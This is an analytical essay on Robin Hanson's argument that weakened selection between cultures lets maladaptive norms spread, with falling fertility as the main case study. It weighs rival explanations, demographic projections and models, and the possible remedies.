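# Robin Hanson's cultural drift argument: weak selection and maladaptive values

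## Hanson's argument that cultural selection has weakened

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2023 that cultural selection, the process behind humanity's success, has broken down. He says that for most of history, societies whose shared norms served them badly shrank or vanished, and neighbours with better norms replaced them. In his view, peace, wealth and worldwide uniformity have since removed most of that selection pressure, while norms change faster than ever. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning change in shared norms and values that is not guided by selection. He expects it to end in a long decline of today's civilization, and considers falling birth rates the clearest sign so far.

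Hanson developed the argument on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*. His index, *My Culture Posts*, includes a 2018 forerunner on value drift, but the main series starts with "What If Culture Is Unstable?" in October 2023. The essay "Beware Cultural Drift" followed in April 2024, and *Our Big Oops*, the most compact statement of the argument, in February 2025. Hanson has not settled on how to phrase it, and in October 2026 he tried out five slogans in a blog post.

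A trait is adaptive when it tends to help the lineage that carries it survive and grow, and maladaptive when it hinders that lineage. The lineage may be a line of people or a culture, and a fair amount of the dispute is about which one is meant.

### Copying, variation and selection

Hanson takes the underlying theory from Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and their student Joseph Henrich. In *Not by Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd argue that only a Darwinian account of culture can explain how one primate came to live in almost every habitat on Earth. In *Cultural Evolution*, Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015) write that adaptive evolution requires that individuals differ, that the differences are passed on, and that some variants survive and spread better than others. Both genes and habits meet these conditions.

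In their example, a young hunter decides how long to make an arrow by averaging the lengths used by the three most successful hunters around. Lengths keep varying because copying is imperfect and hunting luck fluctuates, but if everyone learns this way and some length is best, the group will under many conditions converge on it without anyone understanding aerodynamics. Fijian food taboos likewise protect pregnant women from toxins in fish, and anthropologists who ask about such practices tend to hear only that they are the custom.

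Whole groups compete as well. A village whose customs help it store food or fight together can outgrow its neighbours, absorb them, or be copied by them. Most biologists doubt that selection among groups has much effect on genes, because even a few migrants soon make neighbouring groups genetically similar. Chudek and colleagues argue that culture is different because migrants' children inherit their parents' genes but adopt local customs. This preserves the cultural differences that selection among groups requires.

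Hanson holds a strong form of cultural evolution theory. Daniel Nettle's *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017) notes that "cultural evolution" can mean just the study of how individual learning adds up across a population, which doesn't require believing in cultural Darwinism, the view that cultural change is a process of selection. Hanson does accept cultural Darwinism, and his argument depends on it because he is describing what happens when selection stops.

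### Four parameters, then and now

In Ivan Vendrov's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, covering all the ways a culture can vary. Cultures thrive inside one region of this space and shrink and die outside it. The region moves, and selection works if the cloud of points keeps up with it. This can happen even when most points stray, as long as a few happen to be where the region is heading and then multiply. Whether the cloud keeps up depends on how many points there are, how much better cultures do inside the region than outside it, how fast the region moves, and how much the points drift on their own. Hanson thinks all four factors were at safe levels in 1700 and have since changed for the worse.

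Hanson argues that cultural variety has declined. He estimates that in 1700 most people lived in peasant communities of about a thousand, each grouped around a village. Empires taxed and conscripted them but otherwise cared little how they lived, so the world held hundreds of thousands of largely separate cultures. Nation-building states then forced common languages, measures and markets on their peasants, which left a few hundred national cultures. In the last century, the elites of those nations converged too. Hanson calls their shared norms and status markers, which everyone else copies, the monoculture.

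Selection pressure fell over the same period. Peasants lived near the edge of survival, so a community that adopted a harmful rule about marriage, for example, had no margin for error when famine, plague or war arrived. Rich, healthy and mostly peaceful cultures can survive such mistakes more easily. Hanson's last large example of a culture suppressed through defeat is Austria's after the First World War. The main selection pressure left is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have much effect.

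The conditions that cultures must adapt to are also changing faster. The world economy doubled roughly every thousand years in premodern times and now doubles in under twenty. A move from farm to city, or from factory to office, changes which norms about schooling, marriage and family size are adaptive, and such moves now happen within a single lifetime.

The last parameter is how much cultures change from inside. Peasants tried to do what their parents had done, and their cultures changed without their noticing. Hanson dates the shift to deliberate change to about 1900, when modernist artists and intellectuals began to seek cultural change for its own sake and secondary schools gathered the young into youth cultures that aimed to remake society. In surveys Hanson has run, the young win at least three-quarters of value conflicts with the old. This would be harmless, or even helpful, if youth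 movements responded to whatever was making their society less able to last, but Hanson sees no sign that they do. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds a second source of change. Modern people inherit abstract ideals more than specific rituals, and learners have to infer these ideals from other people's behaviour, so each learns a slightly different version.

The direction of all four changes is hard to deny, but their sizes are less certain. When Vendrov asked for an index of cultural variety, Hanson answered that the difficulty is in weighting the dimensions. The claim about internal change combines two claims. The first, that norms change quickly, is obvious. The second is that these changes are unrelated to what would help a society last, and counting who wins arguments between generations does not help establish it.

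### Why tools improve while norms decay

Hanson uses an analogy with species to answer the objection that cultural evolution seems to have gone very well over the last three centuries. Members of a species must share certain features to interbreed. Because these features cannot vary much within a species, they evolve mainly when some species flourish and split while others die out. Other features vary freely from one animal to the next, and these improve readily in a large species because a useful variant has a large population to spread through.

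Hanson argues that cultures have some features that members can change on their own and others that they share. A firm can try a new machine without permission, and its rivals will copy the machine if it is profitable. A person who breaks a shared norm about marriage or child-rearing loses standing, and some norms have the force of law nearly everywhere. Hanson's example is the sale of organs, which only Iran allows. So when a few huge cultures replace many small ones, tools improve because selection within each culture speeds up, while norms become maladaptive because selection between cultures slows down.

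Hanson thinks the second process matters more than the first, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of one of his talks, lists this as the first premise of his argument. As evidence, he reports that more of today's species descend from rivers, reefs and rainforests, which break life into many small species, than from large open habitats. Likewise, industries with many small firms innovate more than industries with a few big ones. In an April 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he adds that industries progress mostly because better firms displace worse ones, and that company cultures tend to decay even though managers have the money, motive and power to fire people. Rutt, who ran two corporate turnarounds, largely agreed; in one of them, only 10 of the original 110 staff lasted a year.

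This evidence is only suggestive, because rainforests and reefs are also warm and productive, and young industries tend to be both crowded and inventive whatever their firms' cultures are like. When Vendrov asked how big the habitat effect was, Hanson called it substantial and said he would have to go back to the papers. But his argument requires only that there are some important norms that individuals cannot correct on their own.

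Vendrov objects that cultures lack the clear boundaries of species. A company's finance department, for example, may learn more from other finance departments than from the company's own engineers. Hanson concedes this and instead asks, for each behaviour, how strong the pressure to conform is and how large a group it covers. This is better than the species analogy because it makes the problem one of degree. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) supports a similar view with the example of ripped jeans, which meant rebellion among punks and became a curated look in fast fashion. Traits take their meaning from the traits around them and change in clusters that have no sharp boundaries.

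### Wandering off and sliding back

Hanson describes two ways for norms to become maladaptive once selection weakens. One is a random walk, in which norms change in arbitrary directions. A culture that starts with good norms will probably end up with worse ones, because most alternatives are worse.

The other kind of change has a direction, back toward the inclinations of foragers, which humans were for most of their past. Hanson supposes that farming societies prospered by training people out of these inclinations and into hard work, self-control, piety, war and large families. The older inclinations survived. When societies can relax this training without risking hunger or conquest, people slide back. They travel and play more, vote, take more sexual partners, and fight, pray and raise children less. Most readers will see many of these changes as good, and Hanson claims only that a culture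 that lives this way may not last.

Separate societies drifting at random should diverge, while societies reverting to a common human nature should change in the same direction. Rich countries have mostly changed in the same direction, which favours reversion, though a single monoculture drifting at random would look much the same. Hanson also supplies a rival reading. On the Rutt programme, he excluded from drift any change that follows from an inherited response, such as a built-in human reaction to crowding or wealth. If people are disposed to behave like well-fed foragers whenever food is plentiful, the return to forager behaviour is that kind of change. It might still be maladaptive for their lineages in conditions unlike those in which the disposition evolved, but weak selection between cultures would not have triggered it.

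### The arithmetic of selection between cultures

A formula from population genetics, the Price equation, makes the logic exact. Tim Lewens gives a chapter of *Cultural Selection* to its cultural form. Hanson makes his case in words, and what follows is an illustration, not his derivation. Let $z_i$ be the share of people in culture $i$ who keep some norm, and $W_i$ the factor by which that culture grows in a generation. The change in the norm's share across all cultures is

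$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_i, z_i)}{\bar{W}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(W_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{W}},$$

where bars and $\mathrm{E}$ mark averages weighted by each culture's starting size. The first term is selection between cultures: it is positive when cultures that keep the norm more also grow more. The second gathers up everything that happens inside cultures, from individual temptation to copying errors to deliberate reform.

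Suppose the norm is to save seed grain in a bad year, which helps the village but hurts the household. Cultures A and B have 100 people each, and in each the share of people who follow the norm falls by five percentage points a generation.

| | Share keeping the norm (A, B) | Growth factor (A, B) | Between cultures | Within cultures | Overall share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different cultures, unequal growth | 80%, 20% | 1.2, 0.8 | +6 points | −5 points | 50% → 51% |
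| Different cultures, equal growth | 80%, 20% | 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | −5 points | 50% → 45% |
| Identical cultures, unequal growth | 50%, 50% | 1.2, 0.8 | 0 | −5 points | 50% → 45% |

In the top row, A ends with 120 people, 90 of whom save grain, and B ends with 80, 12 of whom do, so 102 of the 200 people save grain. Households are abandoning the norm in both places, yet its share of the combined population rises. That gain disappears if the two groups grow at the same rate or if they are alike, and the modern world Hanson describes has a good deal of both conditions.

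The second term in the equation doesn't have to be negative, so the argument needs outside support for assuming that it is. I chose minus five for the example. If people inside each culture had been learning to save more grain, the norm would have spread even without selection between cultures.

### Is there one monoculture?

Vendrov pointed out to Hanson that some cultural differences still matter for selection, because conservative and religious people have more children than others. Hanson replied that two cultures, or even ten, are very few compared with hundreds of thousands, and that most of the diversity modern people celebrate is in food, clothes and holidays. Fans of Star Trek and Star Wars marry, work and raise children in much the same way, so they will succeed or fail together. Vendrov's follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, agrees that a monoculture exists and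 adds evidence for it, quoting a scholar of Catalan on French families in which grandparents and grandchildren grew up with different languages.

Hanson's reply is less conclusive than it seems. Two cultures were enough for selection in the top row of the table. The between-culture term requires that cultures differ in the norm and in their growth, and Hanson points to small, insular religious groups such as the Amish that differ from the majority in both. Having many cultures raises the odds that at least one already has the norms that new conditions will reward, and it keeps a single mistake from ruining everyone. The loss of variety is therefore real and harmful, but selection between cultures continues, though it has become slow compared with the changes it would need to correct.

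### Copying and migration

Cultures can also decline without anyone dying, because people move to successful societies or imitate them. The growth factor in the Price equation can include converts as well as children, and by this measure selection has been intense in the modern era. Vendrov suggests that by 1870 every nation state had concluded that Britain was winning and that they should copy it, including its suits and football. Hanson similarly thinks liberal institutions spread because other countries feared being left behind.

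Hanson answers that imitation helps only if people imitate the right things. In *Culture-Oriented History* he argues that copying high-status people goes wrong once the markers of status are maladaptive. Chudek and colleagues describe an example from Polynesia, where tattooing was costly, painful and sometimes fatal. Tattoos became a sign of prestige for that reason, and as people copied the prestigious, the tattoos grew larger.

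But a runaway fashion is a case of strong selection for the wrong traits. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues that this is the whole problem. Competition selects too strongly on proxies, the stand-ins for what people actually want, and so removes the variety that long-term adaptation depends on. Hanson's claim still holds in a narrower form. Selection for traits that spread from person to person may be as strong as ever, but selection for traits that sustain a population has weakened. A culture can keep spreading for a long time while its population shrinks.

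A poor fit between old norms and new conditions also need not persist. In their 2026 working paper *Cultural Evolution*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock treat such mismatches as the trigger for cultural adaptation, which occurs partly through what parents pass on and partly through diffusion between people. The question is whether this adaptation can keep pace with an economy that doubles every twenty years.

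### Is "drift" the right word?

Geneticists use "drift" for the effects of chance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* notes that even an early account contrasted it with natural selection. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) found that a simple model of random drift also reproduces the proportions of common and rare cultural variants in first names, archaeological pottery and patent applications, where a few variants are very common and many are rare.

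Hanson uses "drift" in a wider sense. On The Jim Rutt Show he applied the word to any change not due to inherited programmes or selection. This includes change with a direction, as when a boat drifts downstream. It also includes much that other theorists classify separately. Peter Turchin's *The Inertia of Culture* reports that Boyd and Richerson list guided variation and biased transmission as forces alongside drift and natural selection. In guided variation, people alter a custom through trial and thought, then pass on the new version. Hanson's youth movements belong in that category, and calling the changes they made "drift" implies that those changes were aimless before anyone has checked what the movements were trying to achieve.

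Drift in the strict sense would not support Hanson's argument anyway, because chance effects shrink as populations grow, and a monoculture of billions should hardly drift at all. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* offers the answer that copying errors would cancel if people learned from many independent examples, but they often learn from the same few films, songs and historical events. The relevant population is then that small set of examples, which can drift by chance.

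Vendrov had a different complaint about the word "drift". He thought it hardly conveyed the death of cultural diversity, which he saw as the great event, and he remarked that many intellectuals look at the same facts and see something closer to enemy action. Hanson called the term tentative, and had already suggested in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (Hanson 2024) that "maladaptive culture" might be a better name. He did not concede that there was an enemy, since he thinks both sides in a culture war are caught in the same process and will both fall whoever wins. In his essay, Vendrov still suspects an enemy. Hanson's own history does include deliberate acts, because states broke up peasant cultures by force to get richer and field bigger armies. But this also removed a safeguard that nobody knew about, so no one had to intend its loss.

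## Does falling fertility show that selection is too weak?

Hanson's main example of a maladaptive norm is the small family. Demographers track family size with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates for each age. Where few people die young, a rate of about 2.1 is enough for each generation to replace itself. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The UN projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then start to fall (UN Geneva, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024). It estimates an 80% chance that population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

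Those projections may already be too high. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Aris (2026) reports on an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They put the global replacement rate closer to 2.20, because mortality is higher in poor countries, and think global fertility has probably already fallen below it. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. In recent data, 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%.

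The US fertility rate fell to 1.57 in 2025, from 3.65 in 1960 (Chamie 2026, *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*). Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, in *Births*, give a provisional count of 3,606,400 US births for 2025, 1% fewer than the year before. South Korea's rate rose by 0.05 to 0.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). KIHASA, a South Korean research institute, cites work that links the start of this recovery in 2024 to a larger number of women in their early thirties and perhaps to weddings that couples had postponed during the pandemic. Even at 0.8, each generation is less than 40% the size of the one before.

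### From small families to weak selection

Hanson argues in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, a June 2026 post on Overcoming Bias, that healthy species do not shrink in times of plenty and peace. Humans are now richer, healthier and safer than ever, yet in most rich countries they have too few children to replace themselves. He infers that some of the habits people copy must be maladaptive for their own lineages.

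Good evidence suggests that having few children reduces long-term reproductive success. Some biologists have suggested that small families leave more descendants in the end because the children are better provided for. Colleran (2016) reviewed the evolutionary research in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* and found no evidence of this. One study cited in the review, by Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, found that having few children raised descendants' social position but reduced long-term reproductive success.

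But a maladaptive habit is not in itself evidence of weak selection. A habit can become harmful because conditions have changed, and even strong selection needs time to remove it. Hanson accepts this and attributes low fertility to both misfiring and weak selection between cultures. In misfiring, a once adaptive habit becomes maladaptive because the cues that trigger it no longer indicate what they used to. Weak selection lets misfirings last longer and also lets norms change in other harmful ways.

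Colleran separates the origin, spread and maintenance of low fertility, and suggests that each may have different causes. Hanson's rivals can plausibly explain why births began to fall and how small families spread without assuming that selection between cultures has weakened. Weak selection is most useful for explaining why low fertility lasts.

### Misfiring

Hanson lists nine possible misfirings. Contraception lets people follow the usual norms about sex and partnership while having fewer children. Pensions replace children as security in old age. The pursuit of status leads people to move to cities and spend longer in education, and modern media raise expectations by showing high-status lives in detail. He also lists the loss of nearby relatives, who used to make parenting easier.

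Colleran describes a similar view, common among evolutionary psychologists, in which people evolved to strive for sex and status and did not need an explicit desire for a particular family size. On this view, two hundred years of market economies is too short for human psychology to adapt.

If this is right, births should fall when the cues change. A pension or a reliable contraceptive should lower fertility even among a hundred thousand competing cultures, at least at first. We can't predict from weak selection alone when births will fall, or even that they will, since without strong selection norms could also drift towards larger families.

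The evidence that contraception explains the fertility decline is mixed. Colleran notes that withdrawal was important in many historical declines, so modern methods can't be the whole explanation. She also notes that contraceptive users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users, and she found almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from the misfiring perspective. Hanson's nine stories are plausible, but nobody has established how much of the decline each one explains.

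### The cost of children

Economists tend to start from what parents give up to have children. In the version Colleran describes, parents choose between having more children and investing more in each, and a labour market that rewards schooling pushes them towards having fewer. Matthias Doepke and his co-authors, in a chapter for the *Handbook of Family Economics*, focus on how easily women can combine a career with a family. They say family policy, cooperative fathers, favourable social norms and flexible labour markets make this easier.

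On this account, births should respond to prices, working hours and childcare even if nobody's values change. Hanson's account gives no reason to expect that. Aris treats Singapore, one of the richest countries in Asia, as a test. Its fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025. But this is evidence only against the simple idea that people have more children when they can afford them. High wages also make time away from work more expensive, so an economist could expect low fertility in a rich city. The roughly S$7 billion that Singapore has committed to family incentives is for 2026, so the 2025 rate can't show whether that spending works.

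*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) has better evidence on policy. Geruso and Spears argue that policies to raise births can change annual birth rates a lot without much changing the number of children women have over their lives. Parents who bring a birth forward to collect a bonus raise this year's rate and lower a later one. They also find that where lifetime births have fallen low, they have not recovered since.

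Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that none of the standard explanations fits the recent pattern, because fertility has fallen most steeply in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. In their conclusion, reposted by Sawyer (2026) as *New Paper*, they expect fertility rates to settle near 1 in East Asia and perhaps 1.5 in Northern Europe, where families are more egalitarian. After comparing three popular explanations, they arrive at shifts in preferences and norms "more by elimination than by conviction". Their own conjecture is that modernity itself, with its large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

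This gives Hanson some support, since norms remain a possible explanation after others have failed. But the conjecture is also a very broad cost explanation, and it could be true whether selection between cultures was weak or strong.

### Small families as a successful cultural trait

The third rival explanation comes from Richerson and Boyd, Hanson's teachers in cultural evolution. Colleran describes their argument that people compete to become "cultural parents", who pass on ideas, as well as biological parents. A teacher or a chief executive may have delayed having children to get the job, and many more people observe and copy a teacher than copy an ordinary parent. The preferences that led to a small family can therefore spread even while the people who hold them have fewer children.

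In a mathematical model by Kendal, Ihara and Feldman, a preference for low fertility can take over a population even when natural selection strongly favours high fertility, if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman extended the model to a network of groups. Groups in contact with low-fertility groups adopted the preference at lower levels of education than they would have needed in isolation.

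These models predict that fertility decline should spread along lines of contact, such as a shared language or religion, and that countries where it starts later should be less developed when it starts. *Demographic Transitions Past and Present* (2026) finds much of this pattern. With income held constant, countries were more likely to begin a fertility decline when geographically and culturally close countries had already begun one. The models also predict that groups which limit what their members learn from outsiders should keep having large families even within a rich country. Colleran names the Old Order Anabaptists, who include the Amish, as the prime example.

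This explanation is probably the most damaging to Hanson's wording, because it makes the small-family norm a product of strong selection. A commenter on Overcoming Bias described it as memes, or copied ideas, outcompeting genes. As with the Polynesian tattoos, the narrower form of Hanson's claim still holds, but the remedy changes, because having many more cultures would do little for fertility if they all kept copying the same low-fertility elites.

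The evidence for imitation isn't decisive either. A couple may copy a rich neighbour's small family because the neighbour has prestige, or because they infer from the neighbour's choice what children cost. Colleran warns that rival models often make the same predictions about individuals, and reports that researchers have found clearer signs of cultural transmission late in fertility declines than early on.

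Colleran also raises, as an open question, whether low fertility helps groups while hurting the lineages of their members. When a country has fewer children, a larger share of its people work for a time, which speeds up economic growth. The richer country can then attract migrants and imitators. If this effect is large enough, selection between cultures has been favouring small families, and low fertility is a sign that selection is strong. But the economic gain is temporary, because the small generation eventually has to support a larger retired one, so this explanation seems to fit the past century better than the next.

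### Is correction 5.5 times slower?

If misfiring started the decline and imitation spread it, the remaining question for Hanson is how much longer weak selection makes it last. In his June 2026 post, he tried to estimate this by asking five large language models how much faster cultures would correct such misfirings if group norms still evolved as healthily as they did until a few centuries ago. The middle estimate was about 5.5 times faster. Hanson concluded that a problem cultures would once have corrected in about 50 years will now take about 275, and that "culture is indeed broken". Counting from the arrival of the contraceptive pill in 1960, 275 years would end in 2235.

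Nobody observed any corrections, so this is not a measurement. To measure the slowdown, a historian would need a set of past norms that became harmful, with the dates when conditions changed and when each culture recovered or was replaced, and a comparable set from modern times. Hanson offers no such cases, and the 50 years is a round number given without an example. Asking five models helps little, since they learned from much of the same text and their errors are likely to be similar.

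The question also assumed that correction has slowed down. A reader of Overcoming Bias gave GPT 5.5 the same nine stories with the opposite premise, that cultural evolution is now much faster, and asked how much faster correction would be. The model guessed that societies now notice such failures 20 to 100 times faster and change their institutions two to five times faster, while demographic and cultural selection runs at about the same speed as before. The answer depends on the premise in the prompt, so this isn't evidence that correction has sped up, and the 5.5 figure adds nothing to the argument Hanson had already made in words.

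### Will the Amish and the Haredim take over?

Hanson expects insular religious groups with large families to replace today's majority eventually. The usual candidates are the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews). The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimated the Amish population at about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, so it doubled in roughly 20 years. Amish women have about six children each, and around 85% of those children stay Amish. The Israel Democracy Institute counted about 1.4 million Haredim in Israel in 2024, about 14% of the population, with a fertility rate of around 6.5 children per woman. Their retention is harder to measure because some people leave gradually and others join.

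If growth continues at a constant rate, a group of size $N_0$ will after $t$ years have the size

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T}, \qquad T = \frac{G\,\ln 2}{\ln(fr/2)},$$

where $T$ is the doubling time, $G$ the length of a generation, $f$ the number of children per woman and $r$ the share of them who stay. The division by two is there because each child has two parents. The formula ignores converts, early deaths and changes in lifespan. The table uses 25-year generations and a starting population of two million, slightly more than the Amish and Israel's Haredim together.

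| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation | Doubling time | Time to reach one billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 85% | ×2.55 | 19 years | 170 years |
| 6 | 70% | ×2.10 | 23 years | 210 years |
| 4 | 85% | ×1.70 | 33 years | 290 years |
| 4 | 70% | ×1.40 | 52 years | 460 years |
| 3 | 70% | ×1.05 | 355 years | 3,200 years |

The top row is close to what the Amish have achieved since 2000. But going from six children and 85% retention to four children and 70% adds nearly three centuries. A group shrinks once $fr$ falls below 2. With 70% retention, the threshold is just under 2.9 children per woman, which would be high in most rich countries today, though not in Israel.

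There are reasons to expect some movement down the table. Haredi fertility in Israel has already fallen by about one child per woman, from about 7.5 in the early 2000s. In a passage that the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) quotes, Geruso and Spears write that fertility is low or falling among religious as well as secular populations. Growth also makes it harder for a group to stay separate. A small group can rely on a much larger society for markets, medicine and defence while keeping its distance from that society's schools and media, but a group that makes up half the country has to supply more of its own markets, medicine and defence, and may find it harder to keep its children away from outside influences.

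Demographers have argued over a more general version of the same forecast. The UN assumed that fertility settles around a long-run average once a country has completed the transition to small families. In a 2019 paper, Jason Collins and Lionel Page replaced this assumption with a model in which children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. In the model, children from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so fertility rises again and world population ends up larger than the UN expected.

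Arenberg and colleagues replied in 2022 that even if children inherit high fertility, high-fertility parents may have too few children who go on to want large families, which is the $fr < 2$ case above. Fertility is also falling within high-fertility groups, and if even those groups drop below replacement, the population will shrink regardless of what children inherit.

An earlier model by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, which Colleran reviews, shows that the disagreement depends on where children get their preferences. In the model, high fertility always wins eventually if children reliably take their preferences from their parents, but low fertility can persist if they can pick up new preferences elsewhere and new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick seem to lean towards persistence. They think very religious societies are probably the only ones that will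 sustain a fertility rate of even 1.8, although they allow that shifts in the composition of the population could change the trend.

So the forecast depends on whether the Amish and the Haredim can stay insulated, for two centuries or more, from the copying that changed almost everyone else. Nothing rules this out, and the Amish record so far is impressive. If they succeed, selection between cultures would have corrected low fertility, which is awkward for Hanson. His complaint would then be about how long the correction took and what was lost on the way. Whether it would be bad for these groups to replace other cultures is a separate question.

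### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Hanson thinks innovation will stall as the majority shrinks, well before any replacement is complete. The best-known formal version of this argument is by the economist Charles Jones. In many models of growth, living standards rise because people discover new ideas, which everyone can then use. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) finds that if the population in such models keeps falling, living standards stagnate as the population vanishes.

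A simple case shows why. Suppose that ideas grow at a rate proportional to the number of people, that this rate is now $g$ per year, and that population falls by a fraction $\eta$ every year. All the growth still to come then adds up to

$$\int_0^\infty g\,e^{-\eta t}\,dt = \frac{g}{\eta}.$$

A country with the American fertility rate of 1.57, no immigration and 30-year generations would eventually shrink by about 1% a year. If ideas now raise incomes by 1% a year, and that growth rate falls in proportion to the population, all future progress would equal only a century of growth at today's pace. Incomes would level off at about 2.7 times their current level.

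The ceiling on incomes is lower if ideas get harder to find. If the growth rate also falls with the stock of ideas $A$, in proportion to $A^{-\beta}$, incomes level off at $(1+\beta g/\eta)^{1/\beta}$ times their present level. For $\beta = 3$, that is only about 1.6 times.

Jones's argument depends on the assumption that the number of people determines the number of discoveries. Only a small share of people do research, and that share could rise for a long time as more of the world gets a good education. AI could also do research in place of people. According to IIASA, an Austrian research institute, Marois and Lutz (2026) argue that societies can thrive with fewer births if they adapt their pension systems and invest in education and productivity. This addresses the worry about supporting the old better than it addresses Jones's argument, because a country can raise its productivity by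 adopting ideas from abroad, but a world with a shrinking population has no outside source of ideas.

World population will keep growing until about 2056 on the lower projection and until the mid-2080s on the UN's, so a stall in innovation caused by falling population is at least several decades away. Innovation could slow earlier if the countries that do most of the research shrink first and others don't take their place.

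## Would replacement be bad, and could it be prevented?

If insular religious groups eventually replace today's majority, selection between cultures will have worked. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* therefore asks why someone who worries that selection has weakened should mind this outcome.

### Whose problem is it?

Hanson urges people to look at culture from the outside, as the source of humanity's success. In his talk, he warned of centuries with little innovation, a less liberal world, and the loss of much that today's civilization has made. But these are all harms by the standards of one culture, and he said that humanity would not go extinct. The post's author also likes technology and liberalism, but wonders why anyone needs a theory of cultural evolution to say that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad.

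Hanson replied under the post that people value things about their culture that a very different successor would not keep. He said Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its fall and replacement by Christian culture. The outside view helps people notice the threat, but they mind it because they value their own culture. According to another reply in the thread, the fall of such a global culture would probably do damage everywhere, which would give outsiders a reason to care too.

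Replacement is bad for people who value what it would destroy, but an Amish farmer may have little to regret. How much a liberal should regret depends on what the successors keep. Successors sometimes preserve part of an earlier culture, as Christian monks did when they copied much of the Latin literature that survives. One commenter expects the Amish and Mennonites to change as they grow, and thinks liberal offshoots might split away and become the majority again.

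The theory still matters because it changes the remedy. If Hanson is right, small families are only one of the failures that cultural drift will keep producing, and even a baby bonus that raised birth rates would not stop the drift.

Another commenter reads Hanson as making the stronger claim that without selection, norms accumulate errors as genes accumulate mutations, so a society gets worse at achieving whatever it values. That would be bad by anyone's standards. But selection favored cultures that lasted and grew, whether or not they satisfied their members. Much of the change Hanson describes, such as more leisure and sexual freedom, gave people more of what they wanted.

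### Aims that need carriers

Hanson argues more generally in *Neo Social Darwinism* that people with long-term aims should learn from natural selection, because it is our main account of what lasts. To promote something long after you die, you usually need to promote things now that last or help produce other things that last, and these must still serve your aim. Hanson accepts that durable artefacts and long contracts can help, but thinks they have little influence over long periods.

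This seems right, but it applies only to people with long-term aims, and Hanson concedes that few people care much about the world after they are gone. He compares those who care only about the present to drug addicts who seek pleasure even though it will kill them within months. I don't think the comparison works, because such addicts lose years of their own lives. A couple who decide against children can live long and contented lives, and any harm their choice does falls on other people.

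The argument also has limited force for people who care about the distant future but would rather keep their present values than survive by giving them up. Suppose a woman values open inquiry and the freedom to choose her own career. If her society could last ten times as long by giving up a fifth of what she values, she should probably accept, since far more of what she values would exist over time. But if it could last only by giving up both freedoms, the survivors would have none of what she wanted to promote. Hanson's argument gives her a reason to look for a liberal culture that can last, but no reason to choose survival without liberalism.

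Open inquiry could also outlast the families that now practise it if teachers kept passing it on to other people's children. Insular groups make this hard because they grow by shielding their children from such teaching.

Hanson's own attachments are selective in this way. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying he will stay loyal to his loved ones but can't stay loyal to his culture's key norms and status markers. He most wants to save open inquiry.

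### Social Darwinism

"Social Darwinism" is the usual name for attempts to apply the struggle for existence to personal and political choices. Its early proponents applied it to colonies, welfare and race laws, and some considered forced sterilization. Critics fear that people who try to expand their own lineage will end up justifying war, racism or genocide.

Hanson answers that an evolutionary analysis doesn't obviously recommend any of these. Aggressors risk retaliation and censure, their targets might have made better allies, and a culture can benefit from keeping its moral principles even when it could gain by betraying them. But he says he can't guarantee that the analysis will never recommend such things, and he doubts that people always obey principles that forbid them.

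This admission is serious because someone who rejects genocide on principle doesn't want the answer to depend on an estimate of retaliation. Hanson's version treats selection only as a means, so people who use it can still rule out some means in advance. They lose that protection if they come to treat adaptation as the end, and Hanson expects that many people who think this way will find the means and the end hard to tell apart.

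Hanson also argues that it makes less sense to treat morality as independent of evolution now that we see each culture's morals as products of cultural evolution. A commenter objected that Hanson confuses how people reach a moral theory with whether it is true, since people also learned physics through a cultural process. That objection seems correct, but Hanson's advice about means doesn't depend on this argument.

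It is also unclear how much the Darwinian view adds. Samuel Bagg, a political scientist, thinks some version of Darwinism probably applies to society, but argues that social scientists needn't change their practices much as a result. Hanson himself says that natural selection, like supply and demand, doesn't commit an analyst to any particular policy. The analyst has to get the details from elsewhere, and few of them are known in this case.

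In a poll of Hanson's followers on X, only 10% favoured policy that resists Darwinian outcomes. His followers are an unusual group, so the poll is weak evidence of how the public would react.

### Three levels of remedy

In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson groups remedies by how directly they act on culture. Reformers could try to reverse particular trends, restore the conditions under which cultural evolution used to work, or hand the problem to institutions competent enough to solve it. When he polled his followers, 28% preferred reversing trends, 20% restoring the conditions, and 31% changing institutions. The other 21% chose none of these or thought the problem wasn't worth working on.

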